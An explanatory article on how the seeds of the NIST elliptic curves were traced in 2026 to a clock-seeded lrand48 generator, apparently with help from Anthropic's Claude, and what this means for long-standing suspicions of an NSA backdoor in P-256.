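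A class of 2⁶¹ curves is 2¹⁴⁸ times smaller than one of 2²⁰⁹. Plain seed searching could not realistically find a curve in such a class, because only about one usable curve in 2¹⁸⁸ would belong to it. The reply therefore removes the main premise of Koblitz and Menezes's argument, that any useful weak class had to be huge.

The reply also weakens their argument about motive. One possibility Bernstein and Lange have in mind is a weakness that only the holder of a secret key could use. If the curve looked sound to everyone else, the NSA would have had less to fear from Russian or Chinese mathematicians. But the NSA would then have needed to construct weak curves as well as recognise them. Bernstein and colleagues note that every publicly known attack allows this.

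Koblitz and Menezes answered that the procedure was "almost certainly" beyond the NSA in 1997. By their rough calculation, it would have taken at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations, which are elementary steps on single binary digits. They wrote that the same procedure against P-384 would have been even further out of reach. They also thought it highly doubtful that the NSA knew of even 2⁶¹ weak curves that academics had missed.

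In 2024, Bernstein and Lange estimated what the computation would have cost on 266 MHz Pentium II chips, which Intel released in May 1997 at $775 each. They estimated that each chip carried out at least 2⁴² bit operations a second. About half a million of them could do 2⁸⁶ operations in a year, drawing a little over 30 megawatts. The chips would have cost a little under $400 million at list price, roughly a tenth of the annual budget that public sources suggest the NSA had. Supply would not have been an obstacle, because Intel was shipping close to 100 million chips a year at the time.

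The estimate favors the attacker by counting everything the processor does, including decoding its own instructions, as useful work. Multiplying numbers accounts for only about half of the total, so counting that alone would double the number of chips to about a million. The Pentium II came out in the year the NSA made most of its curves, too late for a year-long run on that model, though Bernstein and Lange note that Intel was already using the same manufacturing process in 1995. They concede that the NSA would have had to work faster if records showed that it had only a few months. They also expect closer attention to the details to reduce the number of operations.

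"Almost certainly" was therefore too strong a conclusion to draw from the size of the computation. A computation of 2⁸⁶ operations would have been one of the largest anyone had ever attempted, but a government agency with billions of dollars might have managed it. Bernstein and Lange offered no evidence that the NSA did so, or that a suitable weak class exists. Both sides have some stake in the answer, since Koblitz co-invented elliptic curve cryptography and Bernstein designed Curve25519, the main rival to P-256.

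Both methods of rigging a curve assume that the designer was free to use any 160-bit seed, and nobody could check that assumption until 2026. Valsorda estimates that the reconstruction leaves the designer barely 30 bits of freedom, far short of the 70 that Bernstein and Lange's technique would need.

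## What did the October 2026 reconstruction find?

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic published the origin of the seeds for all five NIST prime curves. Whoever made the seeds used a simple program that started lrand48, a pseudorandom generator in standard C libraries, with the time from the computer's clock. The program then tried the generator's output as seeds, 20 bytes at a time, until one gave a usable curve. The seeds were not made by hashing a phrase. Anyone who runs the generator with the right clock times gets exactly the published seeds.

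### Half an hour with Claude

Valsorda credits the solution to ten people at Anthropic: Nicholas Carlini, Paul Crowley, Henry de Valence, Ava Howell, Iain McGinniss, Amir Omidi, Lucy Sweet, Zack Voase, Steve Weis and John Wood. They used an internal version of Claude. Antipov (2026) writes in a Russian news report, *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, that it needed less than half an hour. That time covers only the attempt that worked. Owen (2026), drawing on the company's post, recounts in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that Anthropic employees had already searched for Solinas's humorous phrase and found nothing.

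Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee who gave Claude the problem did not mention the phrase. People had spent years trying to guess it. Anyone who believed the story had good reason to ignore the digits of the seeds themselves, because SHA-1 output looks random and a hash would have left no pattern to find. Claude guessed instead that the program had used one of the pseudorandom generators that came with C in the 1990s, which do leave patterns. It wrote a scanner to test whether successive chunks of a seed could be successive outputs of one of these generators. Claude's attempt succeeded, but a single success can't show how much leaving out the phrase helped.

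### The missing bit

A seed is 160 bits long, or five 32-bit words, the size most computers of the 1990s handled at once. In some of the seeds, every word begins with a zero. A random seed would have a 1 in 32 chance of this, since each word would be equally likely to begin with a zero or a one.

Owen reports Anthropic's figure of 1 in 5,810 for the probability that at least four of ten random seeds would show the pattern. FIPS 186-2 contains ten seeds, five for the prime curves and five for the rarely used binary curves. The four seeds with the pattern all belong to binary curves. P-256's seed doesn't have it, because its first hexadecimal digit is c, which is 1100 in binary.

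The zeros come from the way lrand48 works. The generator holds a 48-bit number, called its state. Each call updates the state and returns only its top 31 bits, so a program that stores the result in a 32-bit word leaves a zero at the front. GNU's *19.8.3 SVID Random Number Function*, a page from the manual of a widely used C library, describes a sibling function called mrand48, which returns numbers from −2³¹ up to 2³¹ and so fills all 32 bits. If the programmer had called mrand48 instead, the row of zeros would not have appeared.

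These zeros had been in print since 2000. They were a fairly weak clue, because anyone who checks enough patterns will eventually find one with odds of 1 in 5,810 by luck. But they suggested which generator to test.

### Running the generator backwards

The prime-curve seeds lack the zeros because the program that made them kept fewer bits from each call to the random number generator. Valsorda says the program produced one byte (eight bits) per call, so each seed took 20 calls. He names the function as drand48, while Anthropic names lrand48. The two accounts are compatible because both functions use the same generator.

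It is a linear congruential generator. At each step, it multiplies its state by 25,214,903,917, adds 11, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^48, which is the last 48 bits of the result.

A toy version with two-digit states shows why such a generator is easy to reverse. Multiply the state by 21, add 7, and keep the last two digits. Starting from 34, the next three states are 21, 48 and 15. Suppose an outsider sees only the first digit of each, so 2, 4 and 1. Of the ten two-digit states that begin with 2, only 21 leads to a state beginning with 4 and then to one beginning with 1. The outsider now knows the whole state, including the digit that the generator hid. Going back a step is just as easy. Subtract 7 from 21 to get 14, multiply by 81, and keep the last two digits of 1,134. That gives 34, the starting value. (Multiplying by 81 undoes multiplying by 21 because 21 × 81 = 1,701,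 which ends in 01.)

The same principle applies to the real generator, which has about 281 trillion possible states. Each state is 48 bits, or six bytes, so a 20-byte seed contains more than enough information to determine it. Owen explains that Claude recovered the states with LLL, a lattice-reduction algorithm and a standard tool for generators that reveal only part of each state. Claude then stepped each state back towards the start of the run.

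A C program starts this generator by passing a number to the function srand48. The function puts that number in the first 32 bits of the state and fills the last 16 with a fixed pattern, which makes a starting state recognisable. Claude stepped back to states with that pattern and found that their first 32 bits were Unix timestamps, which count seconds since the start of 1970.

According to Owen, most of the work was picking the right kind of generator and noticing the zeros. Standard mathematics then led to the timestamps without trying every second of the 1990s. Cook thought the search had "required a lot of brute force", with some cleverness in coming up with possibilities to check, but this seems to understate the cleverness involved.

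### The timestamps

The table shows the starting value for each NIST prime curve, taken from Valsorda's published list and ordered by when the runs began. A candidate is a 20-byte block of generator output tried as a seed.

| Curve | Starting value (Unix timestamp) | Date and time (UTC) | Published seed is candidate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139 |
| P-521 | 871002724 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136 |
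| P-256 | 871696354 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842 |
| P-384 | 872952608 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688 |
| P-224 | 891607927 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026 |

For P-256, then, the program read the clock at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and passed 871696354 to srand48. It took the first 20 bytes of output as a candidate, put them through the X9.62 recipe to get a coefficient b, and tested the curve. When a candidate failed, the program moved on to the next 20 bytes. The 1,842nd candidate, which came after more than 36,000 bytes of rejected output, was the seed that NIST published. (The program also passed over some usable candidates, for reasons nobody has yet explained.)

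The same method produced five more seeds, which appear in ANSI X9.62 but not in NIST's standard.

| X9.62 curve | Starting value (Unix timestamp) | Date and time (UTC) | Published seed is candidate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime239v1 | 863711343 | 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | 2,185 |
| prime239v2 | 863711343 | 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | 2,320 |
| prime239v3 | 863711343 | 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | 3,048 |
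| prime192v3 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 5,228 |
| prime192v2 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 6,013 |

The ten seeds therefore came from six runs. The three 239-bit curves came from one run, and the two extra 192-bit curves came from the run that produced P-192. A run could produce several curves because the program kept trying candidates after accepting one. The program found the 192-bit curve v3 before v2, so the standard's numbering doesn't match the order in which the curves were found.

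Solinas had been wrong about the phrase, but the dates fit the rest of the history well. They range from May 1997 to April 1998, when the X9 committee was working on its standard. The seeds for P-192 and P-256 appear in both the X9 and NIST standards, as expected if one person supplied them to both. The six runs began between 7:52 a.m. and 9:52 p.m. in the time zone of the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. Somebody could have been starting a program by hand at those times, although two of the runs began on a weekend.

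### Could the match be a coincidence?

The BADA55 experiments showed that anyone with enough freedom to adjust a formula can make it produce almost any number, so a reconstruction is meaningful only if specifying it takes much less information than the seeds it reproduces contain.

The generator's inputs are a timestamp and a candidate number. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the highest candidate number in the tables is 7,026. That allows about 440 billion combinations, or a little under 40 bits of information. The generator reproduces all 160 bits of a seed from these two inputs.

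If the seed were unrelated to the generator, the chance of the remaining 120 bits matching would be about one in 10³⁶.

A chance match is very unlikely, however many other explanations Claude tried first. Even if it had tried a billion different generators and ways of arranging their output, far more than half an hour of sensible guesses would include, the chance of a false match for one seed would be only about one in 10²⁷. Trying enough procedures can put BADA55 into a coefficient, but nobody can get a 120-bit match that way. The same procedure also accounts for ten seeds, and only the timestamp and the candidate number differ between them.

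Finding a state with the fixed pattern that srand48 leaves in its last 16 bits proves little, because those bits take every possible value once in every 65,536 steps. Stepping back far enough from any state will therefore reach the pattern. The stronger evidence is in the other 32 bits. Read as clock times, 32-bit numbers cover 136 years, yet all ten seeds lead back to starting values less than eleven months apart, in the period when the NSA was making the curves.

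Antipov's conclusion that coincidence is practically excluded is, if anything, cautious. The calculation above establishes that the generator produced the seeds, but not whether somebody could have picked a convenient clock time.

### Valsorda's check and the bounty

After the team claimed the bounty on 15 October 2026, Valsorda checked the result by writing his own version of the algorithm in the Go programming language. For each timestamp, his program builds a curve from each candidate in order and tests it by the rules of X9.62. It found all ten published seeds.

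According to Owen, Anthropic also published the timestamps, the candidate numbers and a short Python program that regenerates the seeds. Valsorda's program gives the same result, but his check also covers the search that led to each curve.

Valsorda worked from a description of the method, so he confirmed the answer but not how Claude reached it. The claims about the half hour, the lack of a hint about the phrase and the division of labour between Claude and the ten people come only from Anthropic's account. Anyone with a C library can check the numbers, so the finding about the seeds' origin doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic or Omidi, who helped to fund the prize before sharing in the winning claim.

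The team won both halves of the prize at once, and the total tripled to $36,864 because the money went to charity. Robinson acknowledged the donation on behalf of ISRG on 29 October and said the answer "strengthens confidence in cryptography that secures much of the web".

### No attack and no change to the curves

Owen quotes Anthropic's statement that the result is "not a cryptographic break, new attack, or weakness in the ECDSA curves". Anthropic told readers to take the news as "a fun closing chapter". The curves' equations and base points are unchanged, and existing keys and signatures work as before. Nobody needs to replace a certificate or update software.

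The seeds came from a generator that is easy to reverse, but this doesn't help anyone attack the curves, because the seeds were never secret. Anyone who wanted to attack the curves has had them since 2000. Learning that P-256's seed came from a clock reading in August 1997 gives an attacker no new equation and no other help in finding k from G and kG. The same generator would be disastrous for a private key. An attacker who knew that a key was made from lrand48 and a clock reading could try every second of the likely period, and an ordinary computer can easily search 40 bits' worth of possibilities.

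The pattern in the generator's output does not carry over to the curves, because the X9.62 procedure first hashes each seed with SHA-1, which scrambles an orderly input as thoroughly as a random one. Even an all-zero seed would be acceptable in this respect.

Cook adds that the discovery does not make language models a threat to encryption. Claude worked out how somebody made a public number in 1997, which is a different task from finding a weakness in the mathematics that protects a key. The discovery did not make the discrete logarithm problem on the NIST prime curves any easier.

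## Does the reconstruction rule out a deliberately chosen seed?

A designer could still have chosen the clock reading that started the generator, which would have given them some control over the seed. That control would have been far too limited for the method of rigging P-256 that Bernstein and Lange described in 2017. It would have been enough to find a weak curve if about one in a billion usable curves were weak, but mathematicians have found no weakness in curves of this kind that is anywhere near that common.

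### Valsorda's count

Valsorda imagined a dishonest designer with a generous range of choices. The designer could start the generator from any second in 1997 or 1998, regardless of the actual time, and publish any of the first 16 curves in the run that pass all the public tests. Two years contain 63,072,000 seconds, which is about 26 bits, and the choice among 16 curves adds another 4. The total is just over a billion choices, or "barely 30 bits of freedom".

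That allowance is generous, because all ten reconstructed seeds started from clock readings within eleven months of each other, and none of the five NIST prime curves comes later than fourth among the usable curves in its run. The designer would have had about 110 million choices, or 27 bits, within those limits.

Until October 2026, nobody outside the NSA could rule out any of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the only known limit on a search was the agency's computing power. The reconstruction shows that even a designer with unlimited computing power would have had only a billion usable curves to choose from.

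Bernstein and Lange's scenario needed far more. The NSA would have built two large collections of curves over the P-256 prime, one from seeds and one of weak curves that it had constructed, and looked for a curve in each with the same order. With 2⁶¹ prime-order curves in each collection and about 2¹²² possible prime orders, the agency could expect roughly one match. (The scenario's 70 bits count every curve in both collections, including the great majority that don't have prime order.)

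If seeds can supply only 2³⁰ prime-order curves, the expected number of matches falls to 2³⁰ × 2⁶¹ / 2¹²², which makes the chance of success about one in two billion. To expect one match, the agency would have had to construct about 2⁹² weak curves. That is 64 curves for each of the 2⁸⁶ bit operations that Koblitz and Menezes estimated for the whole original computation. Valsorda is therefore right that the findings "completely rule out" the technique for P-256.

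He also writes that 30 bits are too few for any "NOBUS" ("nobody but us") backdoor, meaning a weakness that only its maker can use. This is true if the maker starts with a secret number and computes the public constant from it, because 30 bits allow only about a billion secrets and an outsider could try them all. It is less clearly true if the backdoor relies on a secret mathematical method that works on one curve in a billion, since the maker could search the billion available curves for a suitable one.

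Valsorda's count treats the program as fixed, but a suspicious reader could object that the NSA might have tried other generators, other ways of cutting the output into bytes, or other ways of turning the time into a starting value. The BADA55 experiments showed that a designer can choose from many natural-looking procedures. A thousand alternative programs would raise the total to about 40 bits, and a million to about 50. Even with 50 bits, Bernstein and Lange's technique would have had only about one chance in 2,000 of succeeding. The designer also couldn't have tuned the program to each curve separately, because the same program produced all ten seeds.

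### What a billion choices could still reach

Suppose one usable curve in a billion is weak. A designer who searches a billion of them has about a 63% chance of finding at least one weak curve. If only one in a trillion is weak, the chance drops to about one in a thousand. If one in a million is weak, the designer can expect to find about a thousand weak curves to choose from.

The reconstruction therefore restores the step in Koblitz and Menezes's argument that Bernstein and Lange had removed. Any weak class the NSA could have found must contain at least about 2²¹⁹ curves over the P-256 prime.

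The known attack on curves whose order equals p gives some sense of how plausible it is that such a large class has stayed hidden. The attack works for only one of about 2¹²² possible prime orders. A one-in-a-billion class would be about 2⁹² times as common as the curves this attack breaks.

The weakness would also have to be severe enough for the NSA to recover keys. Bernstein and Lange call a curve weak if solving discrete logarithms on it takes noticeably fewer operations than the square root of the size of its field. By that definition, P-256 would be weak if an attack cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹¹⁵, but nobody could carry out that attack, so a class of curves with that weakness would have been no use to the NSA.

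A large class of weak curves could still have gone unnoticed, as Bernstein and Lange had already pointed out. But to have chosen a seed that gives a weak curve, the NSA would have to have known by 1997 of an attack that works on curves with no visible special structure and that specialists have missed ever since. Nobody can put a probability on that. The theory now requires much more than it did before October 2026, when a small and exotic class would have been enough.

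### The usable curves that the program skipped

The simplest honest method would have been to publish the first usable curve in each run, but only some of the published curves are the first in their run. When Valsorda reran the generator up to the last published seed in each of the six runs, he found a total of 21 usable candidates, and the standards contain only ten of them.

| Start of run (UTC) | Published curves and their candidate numbers | Usable candidates skipped |
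|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997 | prime239v1 (2,185), prime239v2 (2,320), prime239v3 (3,048) | 36; 1,562; 2,491; 2,682; 2,863 |
| 18 May 1997 | P-192 (139), prime192v3 (5,228), prime192v2 (6,013) | 2,198; 5,405 |
| 8 August 1997 | P-521 (1,136) | None |
| 16 August 1997 | P-256 (1,842) | 876 |
| 30 August 1997 | P-384 (2,688) | None |
| 3 April 1998 | P-224 (7,026) | 777; 1,485; 5,736 |

P-192, P-384 and P-521 were the first usable candidates in their runs. P-256 was the second and P-224 the fourth. The other seven skipped candidates came from the two May runs, which also produced the extra curves in ANSI X9.62.

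These figures already allow for one unwritten rule that Valsorda worked out. The program rejected any curve whose order had more binary digits than p. The order can be slightly larger or smaller than p. For P-521, p is 2⁵²¹ − 1, the largest number with 521 binary digits, so any larger order has 522 digits. The rule therefore excluded about half of the possible orders. It has the same effect for P-192, P-224 and P-384, whose primes are also very close to a power of two.

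The order of prime239v2 is larger than p but has 239 binary digits, which doesn't fit a stricter rule that the order must be smaller than p. The programmer's motive was probably convenience. On a computer that stores numbers in 32-bit words, a 193-bit order needs seven words and a 192-bit order needs only six.

The rule can't explain why the program skipped candidate 876 in the P-256 run. The P-256 prime is about 2²²⁴ below 2²⁵⁶, and a curve's order can exceed the prime by only far less than that. No curve over that prime has an order of 257 bits, so the rule never rejects anything there.

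Valsorda tried several explanations for the eleven remaining rejections and found that none fit well. One is that some of the curve tests needed random numbers, for instance to pick a point on the curve, and drew them from the same generator. This would have used up output that the program would otherwise have tried as seeds, so it would have skipped some usable candidates. But Valsorda notes that the gaps aren't regular. The tests would also have had to use output in multiples of 20 bytes, because every published seed falls where it would if the program had read one 20-byte block after another.

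Valsorda's other suggestion is a bug that made one of the algorithms return the wrong answer half the time. This is plausible because point counting was hard in 1997. If the program accepted each usable curve with probability one half, the published curve would on average be the second usable one in its run. That is close to the actual average position for the five NIST prime curves, which is 1.8. But nobody has identified such a bug, and many other rules that reject about half of all curves would fit equally well.

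According to Owen, Anthropic doesn't know what the criteria were or whether the skipping was accidental. Anthropic considers it implausible that anyone selected weakened curves, because the program skipped so few candidates.

The share of rejected curves supports that conclusion. The program kept ten of 21 usable curves, so if it had been secretly testing for weak curves and keeping only those, roughly half of all usable curves would have to be weak. A test for a one-in-a-billion weakness would have rejected about a billion usable curves before accepting one. The designer of P-256 could choose between candidates 876 and 1,842, which is one bit of freedom, and the designer of P-224 could choose among four candidates, which is two bits. Skipping candidates gave no freedom for P-192, P-384 and P-521.

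The NSA could also have been discarding curves it knew to be weak, much as it had once used secret knowledge to strengthen DES. That theory has the same difficulty, since the secret test would have rejected about half of all curves that pass the public tests. The eleven rejected seeds are now public, so anyone with a theory about what the NSA was looking for can compare the rejected curves with the published ones.

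### Could somebody have picked the timestamps?

Skipping a few candidates gives a designer very little freedom, so a dishonest one would also have had to choose the clock reading. The seed for P-256 doesn't show why its run began at 01:52:34. Owen compares the generator to a lottery-ticket machine that works from the time of day, and concedes that somebody could in principle have kept trying until a suitable number came out.

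A designer could have chosen a seed deliberately by passing invented times to srand48, or by launching the program repeatedly and discarding unwanted results. Nobody could tell from the seed itself how many launches came before it.

The next table shows how many usable curves a designer would have had to choose from under different assumptions about P-256.

| What the designer could choose | Usable curves available | Rarest weak class within reach |
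|---|---|---|
| Any 160-bit seed | About 2¹⁵² | Depends on computing power |
| Any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 usable curves | About a billion | One in a billion |
| Any second in 1997–98 and either of the first two usable curves | About 126 million | One in 126 million |
| Either of the first two usable curves after one genuine clock reading | 2 | One in two |

The candidate numbers rule out the simplest search for a rare weakness, in which the designer starts the program once and lets it run until a weak curve turns up. If one usable curve in a million had the weakness, that search would typically have gone through hundreds of millions of candidates, but the seed for P-256 was candidate number 1,842. The designer would instead have had to keep restarting the program, abandoning each run after a few usable curves.

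It is hard to see why anyone choosing a seed deliberately would have limited the search to clock readings. Bernstein and colleagues describe curve standardisation as a game in which the designer has to supply a curve, a base point and supporting data that meet the public's standard of acceptability. When the NSA made its curves, the X9.62 rules accepted any 160-bit seed, so the restriction would have given up 130 bits of freedom without making the curves any more acceptable. It might have been useful as a disguise if somebody later recovered the generator, but a designer with such a good cover story would have had every reason to use it. The NSA gave no explanation, and Solinas later gave Bernstein a different account, which was wrong.

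That argument is weaker if the designer was careless rather than cunning. Someone searching for a fairly common weakness might have used a generator started from the clock because it was convenient, and restarted it after each result without thinking about the trace this would leave. At the speed of the 1998 experiment, a thousand PCs could have searched for a one-in-a-million weakness in about five months.

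The dates weakly suggest that the NSA didn't spend months on each curve. The runs for P-521, P-256 and P-384 all began in August 1997, the first two eight days apart. If the clock readings are genuine and the agency worked on one curve at a time, the search for P-256 had fewer than 700,000 possible starting times, or about 19 bits. But nobody outside the NSA knows whether it worked that way, and a designer could have invented the times.

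### An honest seed can still give a weak curve

If the NSA started the program once and accepted what came out, P-256 is in effect a random choice from the usable curves over its prime. Its chance of being weak then equals the fraction of those curves that are weak, whether that is one in a billion or one in a hundred. If all of them are weak, P-256 is weak even if the NSA chose it honestly.

The reconstruction explains only the choice of b. The seeds played no part in the choice of the prime or the coefficient −3, so a weakness that came from the shape of the prime would affect P-256 even if its seed was picked innocently.

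In December 2026, the NSA warned that new findings had affected the security of some widely used cryptography. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies the affected systems as elliptic curve cryptography. He suspects that by 2015 the NSA knew of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves in general. This is speculation, and Wang presents it as such. His theory covers Curve25519, which Bernstein designed, as well as P-256, so it doesn't depend on a rigged seed. If he is right, people had reason to worry about P-256 even though the suspicion about its seed was mistaken.

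### "Exonerated" or "much less plausible"?

Commentators in October 2026 agreed that the discovery was good news for the NIST curves but differed in how much they said it proved. Cook went furthest. He declared the curves exonerated, wrote that Anthropic had shown they "were not seeded with a backdoor", and concluded that Solinas had found the seeds in good faith. Anthropic was more careful, saying in Owen's paraphrase that its findings made deliberate backdoors much less plausible. Antipov also noted that the result doesn't prove mathematically that nobody was looking for a hidden property.

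Anthropic's wording fits the evidence better. Cook's would be justified if the reconstruction had shown that the designer had no choice, but it doesn't show how many times the designer started the program. Good faith is by far the simplest explanation for a program started from the clock and for such small candidate numbers. But this is an inference about the designer's conduct, which the numbers alone can't establish.

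Steve Gibson, who discussed the discovery on the podcast Security Now, also took it as strong reassurance that the curves weren't intentionally weakened. TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the episode, adds that the NSA probably used "routine, transparent methods". The method was certainly routine, but it wasn't transparent, because the agency didn't disclose it and outsiders took 26 years to work it out.

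In October, before the NSA's announcement, Valsorda wrote that he would now personally recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, though he expected post-quantum signatures to replace them soon. Besides the seeds, he cited newer ways of signing that protect against a bad choice of the secret number k, arithmetic code with a mathematical proof of correctness, and formulas from 2015 that add any two points without special cases. These improvements answer Bernstein and Lange's separate complaint from 2013 that safe software for the NIST curves was hard to write.

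Coverage up to early December 2026 includes no response to the reconstruction from Bernstein, Lange, Koblitz, Green or Schneier, who are among the people most closely associated with the dispute. Robinson lists Green among those who put up money for the bounty but doesn't quote him. Wang reports that Menezes shares his suspicion about what the NSA knew by 2015, but that suspicion concerns the December announcement, not the seeds.

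One of Bernstein and Lange's earlier objections applies almost unchanged to the new explanation. They had argued that recovering Solinas's joke wouldn't prove his innocence, because he could have chosen from about 1.5 billion similar jokes. Valsorda counts about a billion combinations of clock time and position that the designer could have chosen from. By this measure, the joke people had hoped to find would have been slightly weaker evidence of innocence than a timestamp. A timestamp is also better evidence because, unlike a joke, which somebody has to make up, a program can read it from the clock without anyone choosing it.

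## Which parts of the curves' origin are still unexplained?

FIPS 186-2 lists 15 curves, ten of which have seeds. The October 2026 reconstruction explains nine of those seeds but only one of the 15 base points. The original program is still missing, and the NSA employee who supplied the seeds remembered a method that didn't produce them. Most of these gaps would have been no use to a dishonest designer. The exception is the one seed still unexplained, which belongs to a rarely used curve called B-163.

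### The base points

The procedure that turns a seed into a curve doesn't supply a base point, so whoever made the curves had to pick one for each. Owen reports that Anthropic traced six base points to the random number generator in FreeLIP, Arjen Lenstra's library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Nobody had explained a NIST base point before. Antipov says the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 are still unexplained.

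| Curves | Start of seed run | Origin of base points |
|---|---|---|
| prime239v1, prime239v2, prime239v3 | 15 May 1997 | FreeLIP's generator |
| P-192, prime192v2, prime192v3 | 18 May 1997 | FreeLIP's generator |
| P-521, P-256, P-384 | August 1997 | Unknown |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998 | Unknown |

All six traced base points belong to curves from May 1997, and the four untraced ones belong to later curves. Perhaps somebody changed the part of the program that produced base points over the summer, but nobody has confirmed this. A program that counts points on curves needs a library for long numbers, so its use of FreeLIP is unsurprising. The presence of FreeLIP also counts slightly against Valsorda's idea that the program skipped usable candidates because its curve tests were using up the seed generator's output, since the program had a second generator available.

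Four base points are still unexplained, but on a curve of prime order the choice of base point can't hide a weakness in the discrete logarithm problem, because an attacker can convert a discrete logarithm from one base point to any other. This is true even though the designer had more freedom in choosing a base point than in choosing a 160-bit seed, since about 2²⁵⁶ points on P-256 could serve as its base point.

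Suppose the NSA could solve discrete logarithms only when the base point was a special point G. A cautious user picks a different base point H, a private key k, and publishes Q = kH. The agency can still find k in three steps:

1. Solve H = hG for h.
2. Solve Q = qG for q.
3. Divide q by h, modulo the order of the curve.

On the 17-point curve y² = x³ − 3x + 1 (mod 11), let G be (0, 1) and H be (6, 10). A user with private key 7 publishes Q = 7H, which is (10, 6). The attacker solves two discrete logarithm problems instead of one, finding that H = 3G and Q = 4G. Dividing 4 by 3 modulo 17 then gives the key, 7, because 7 × 3 = 21 leaves a remainder of 4.

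A weakness at one base point would therefore break the whole curve, so replacing G wouldn't help. Prime order makes every point a multiple of every other point and ensures that the division in the last step works. On a curve with 16 points, a careless designer could choose a base point with only two different multiples, leaving only two possible public keys.

NIST's *Recommended Elliptic Curves for Federal Government Use* (July 1999) suggests that users might generate their own base points "to ensure cryptographic separation of networks". Separate base points would stop two networks from accepting each other's keys by accident, but they would give little protection against somebody who could solve discrete logarithms on the curve.

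This argument covers the recovery of private keys, but the base point can matter for forging a signature without the key. If software lets a signer supply the base point and doesn't check it, a forger can take someone else's public key and construct a base point for which they know a matching private key. Windows had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2020-0601, which Microsoft fixed in January 2020 after the NSA reported it. When Windows compared a certificate with one it trusted, it checked the public key but not the base point.

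The forger has to choose the base point after seeing the victim's key. The standards fixed their base points before anyone created keys with them, so the NSA couldn't have prepared this attack in 1997. A secret relationship between two published points can also be dangerous, as in Dual_EC_DRBG, but each NIST curve has only one published point.

### The binary curves

The coordinates on a binary curve are strings of bits instead of whole numbers modulo a prime. NIST's 1999 list gives two binary curves at each of five sizes. One is a Koblitz curve, which has coefficients of 0 or 1 and needs no seed. The other has a seed and is named for the length of its coordinates, so B-163 uses 163-bit strings.

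Valsorda mentions in a postscript that the Anthropic team also worked out the seeds of the B-curves, "but no one uses those, so who cares". This slightly overstates the result, since Antipov reports that the team couldn't recover the seed of B-163. The published seeds already show a difference, and the next table lists the first hexadecimal digit of each of the five 32-bit words in a seed.

| Curve | First digit of each word | Origin of seed |
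|---|---|---|
| B-163 | 8, 5, d, 7, e | Unknown |
| B-233 | 7, 7, 0, 4, 0 | lrand48 |
| B-283 | 7, 7, 2, 2, 0 | lrand48 |
| B-409 | 4, 5, 7, 4, 4 | lrand48 |
| B-571 | 2, 3, 4, 0, 7 | lrand48 |

A word whose first hex digit is 7 or less begins with a zero bit, the pattern that led Claude to lrand48. Three of the five words in B-163's seed begin with a one bit. That doesn't rule out the same generator, because the seeds of the prime curves don't have the pattern either.

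The other four seeds pose a smaller puzzle, because their starting values, read as ordinary Unix timestamps, fall in February 1984. That is too early, since Miller and Koblitz had not yet proposed elliptic curve cryptography. Owen explains that doubling the values gives 17 April 1998, and Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading.

Doubling the numbers to get a sensible date affects only the date. It looks like the kind of adjustment that can make almost any theory fit, but the generator reproduces the four seeds from the undoubled numbers, so the evidence that lrand48 produced them doesn't depend on what the numbers meant. The corrected date is also plausible, two weeks after the run that produced P-224. By then somebody had changed the program in at least one other way, since it now filled each 32-bit word from a single call to the generator instead of taking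 one byte per call.

Halving the clock reading wouldn't have helped a dishonest designer. If the program dropped any remainder, the starting value would have changed only every two seconds, leaving half as many values to choose from in a given period.

As far as outsiders can tell, B-163's designer could have used any 160-bit seed, so every pre-October 2026 argument about seed searching still applies to that curve. Bernstein and Lange also call the security story for binary curves "more complicated and less stable" than for prime curves, because several attacks exploit smaller fields inside the large one. But NIST's five binary fields all have prime bit lengths, so the only smaller field inside each is the trivial one with two elements. The known attacks of this kind therefore don't offer an easy way to break B-163.

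Few people have reason to worry about a backdoor in B-163. Brainpool's standard and the NSA's Suite B already required prime fields, and NIST deprecated all binary curves, including B-163, in 2023. B-163 is the smallest of them, and NIST intended it to match an 80-bit secret key, the same strength as P-192, which NIST no longer allows for protecting new data. A backdoor in B-163 could threaten old systems and old recordings of encrypted traffic, but it would reveal nothing about a key on P-256.

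### A remembered phrase and a clock

Jerome Solinas told Bernstein that he and Bob Reiter had hashed a joke. Explanations of the reconstruction usually attribute his mistake to the passage of time. Cook writes that his memory had faded, and Valsorda that "memory can play tricks on everyone". Solinas remembered a method, but the wrong one, so Robinson slightly understates the problem by saying that nobody could remember exactly how the two engineers had made the seeds.

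Much of Solinas's account resembles what the program did. The program tried one candidate after another, which could have become the counter he remembered. It also used SHA-1, but to derive the curve from the seed, rather than the seed from a phrase. The joke could have come from elsewhere in X9.62, where other seeds spell out a cryptographer's name. After seventeen years, he might have combined these into one story. This is a guess, but it would explain his account without assuming he made anything up.

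Reiter wrote the code, so Solinas may also have been remembering a plan. The two could have agreed to hash a joke before Reiter used a generator already on the computer. Or they may have hashed a phrase for something else, such as an early draft. B-163's seed and the unexplained base points might have come from hashed phrases, though nobody has published a phrase that produces any of them.

A less charitable explanation is that Solinas made up the phrase story to mislead people. It did mislead them, but the truth would have served him better, because anyone could have confirmed a list of clock readings in minutes. Nobody could find the message that the phrase story depended on, so the story left the NSA under suspicion until after his death.

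People could still reasonably believe him after the early searches failed. Suppose you gave the phrase story a 90% chance of being true, and thought a thorough search would find the phrase half the time if it existed. After one failed search, you should still have given the story about an 82% chance. Each further failure should have lowered that, but by less if the searchers were all trying similar phrases.

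Solinas's account had little independent support. The four people who told Steve Weis the story may all have heard it from Solinas, and no document or surviving computer file backed it up. Solinas was right that 1997 was the main year and that the seeds came from trying many candidates, but he was wrong about the most specific and most doubtful part of his account, which was what the program used as its input.

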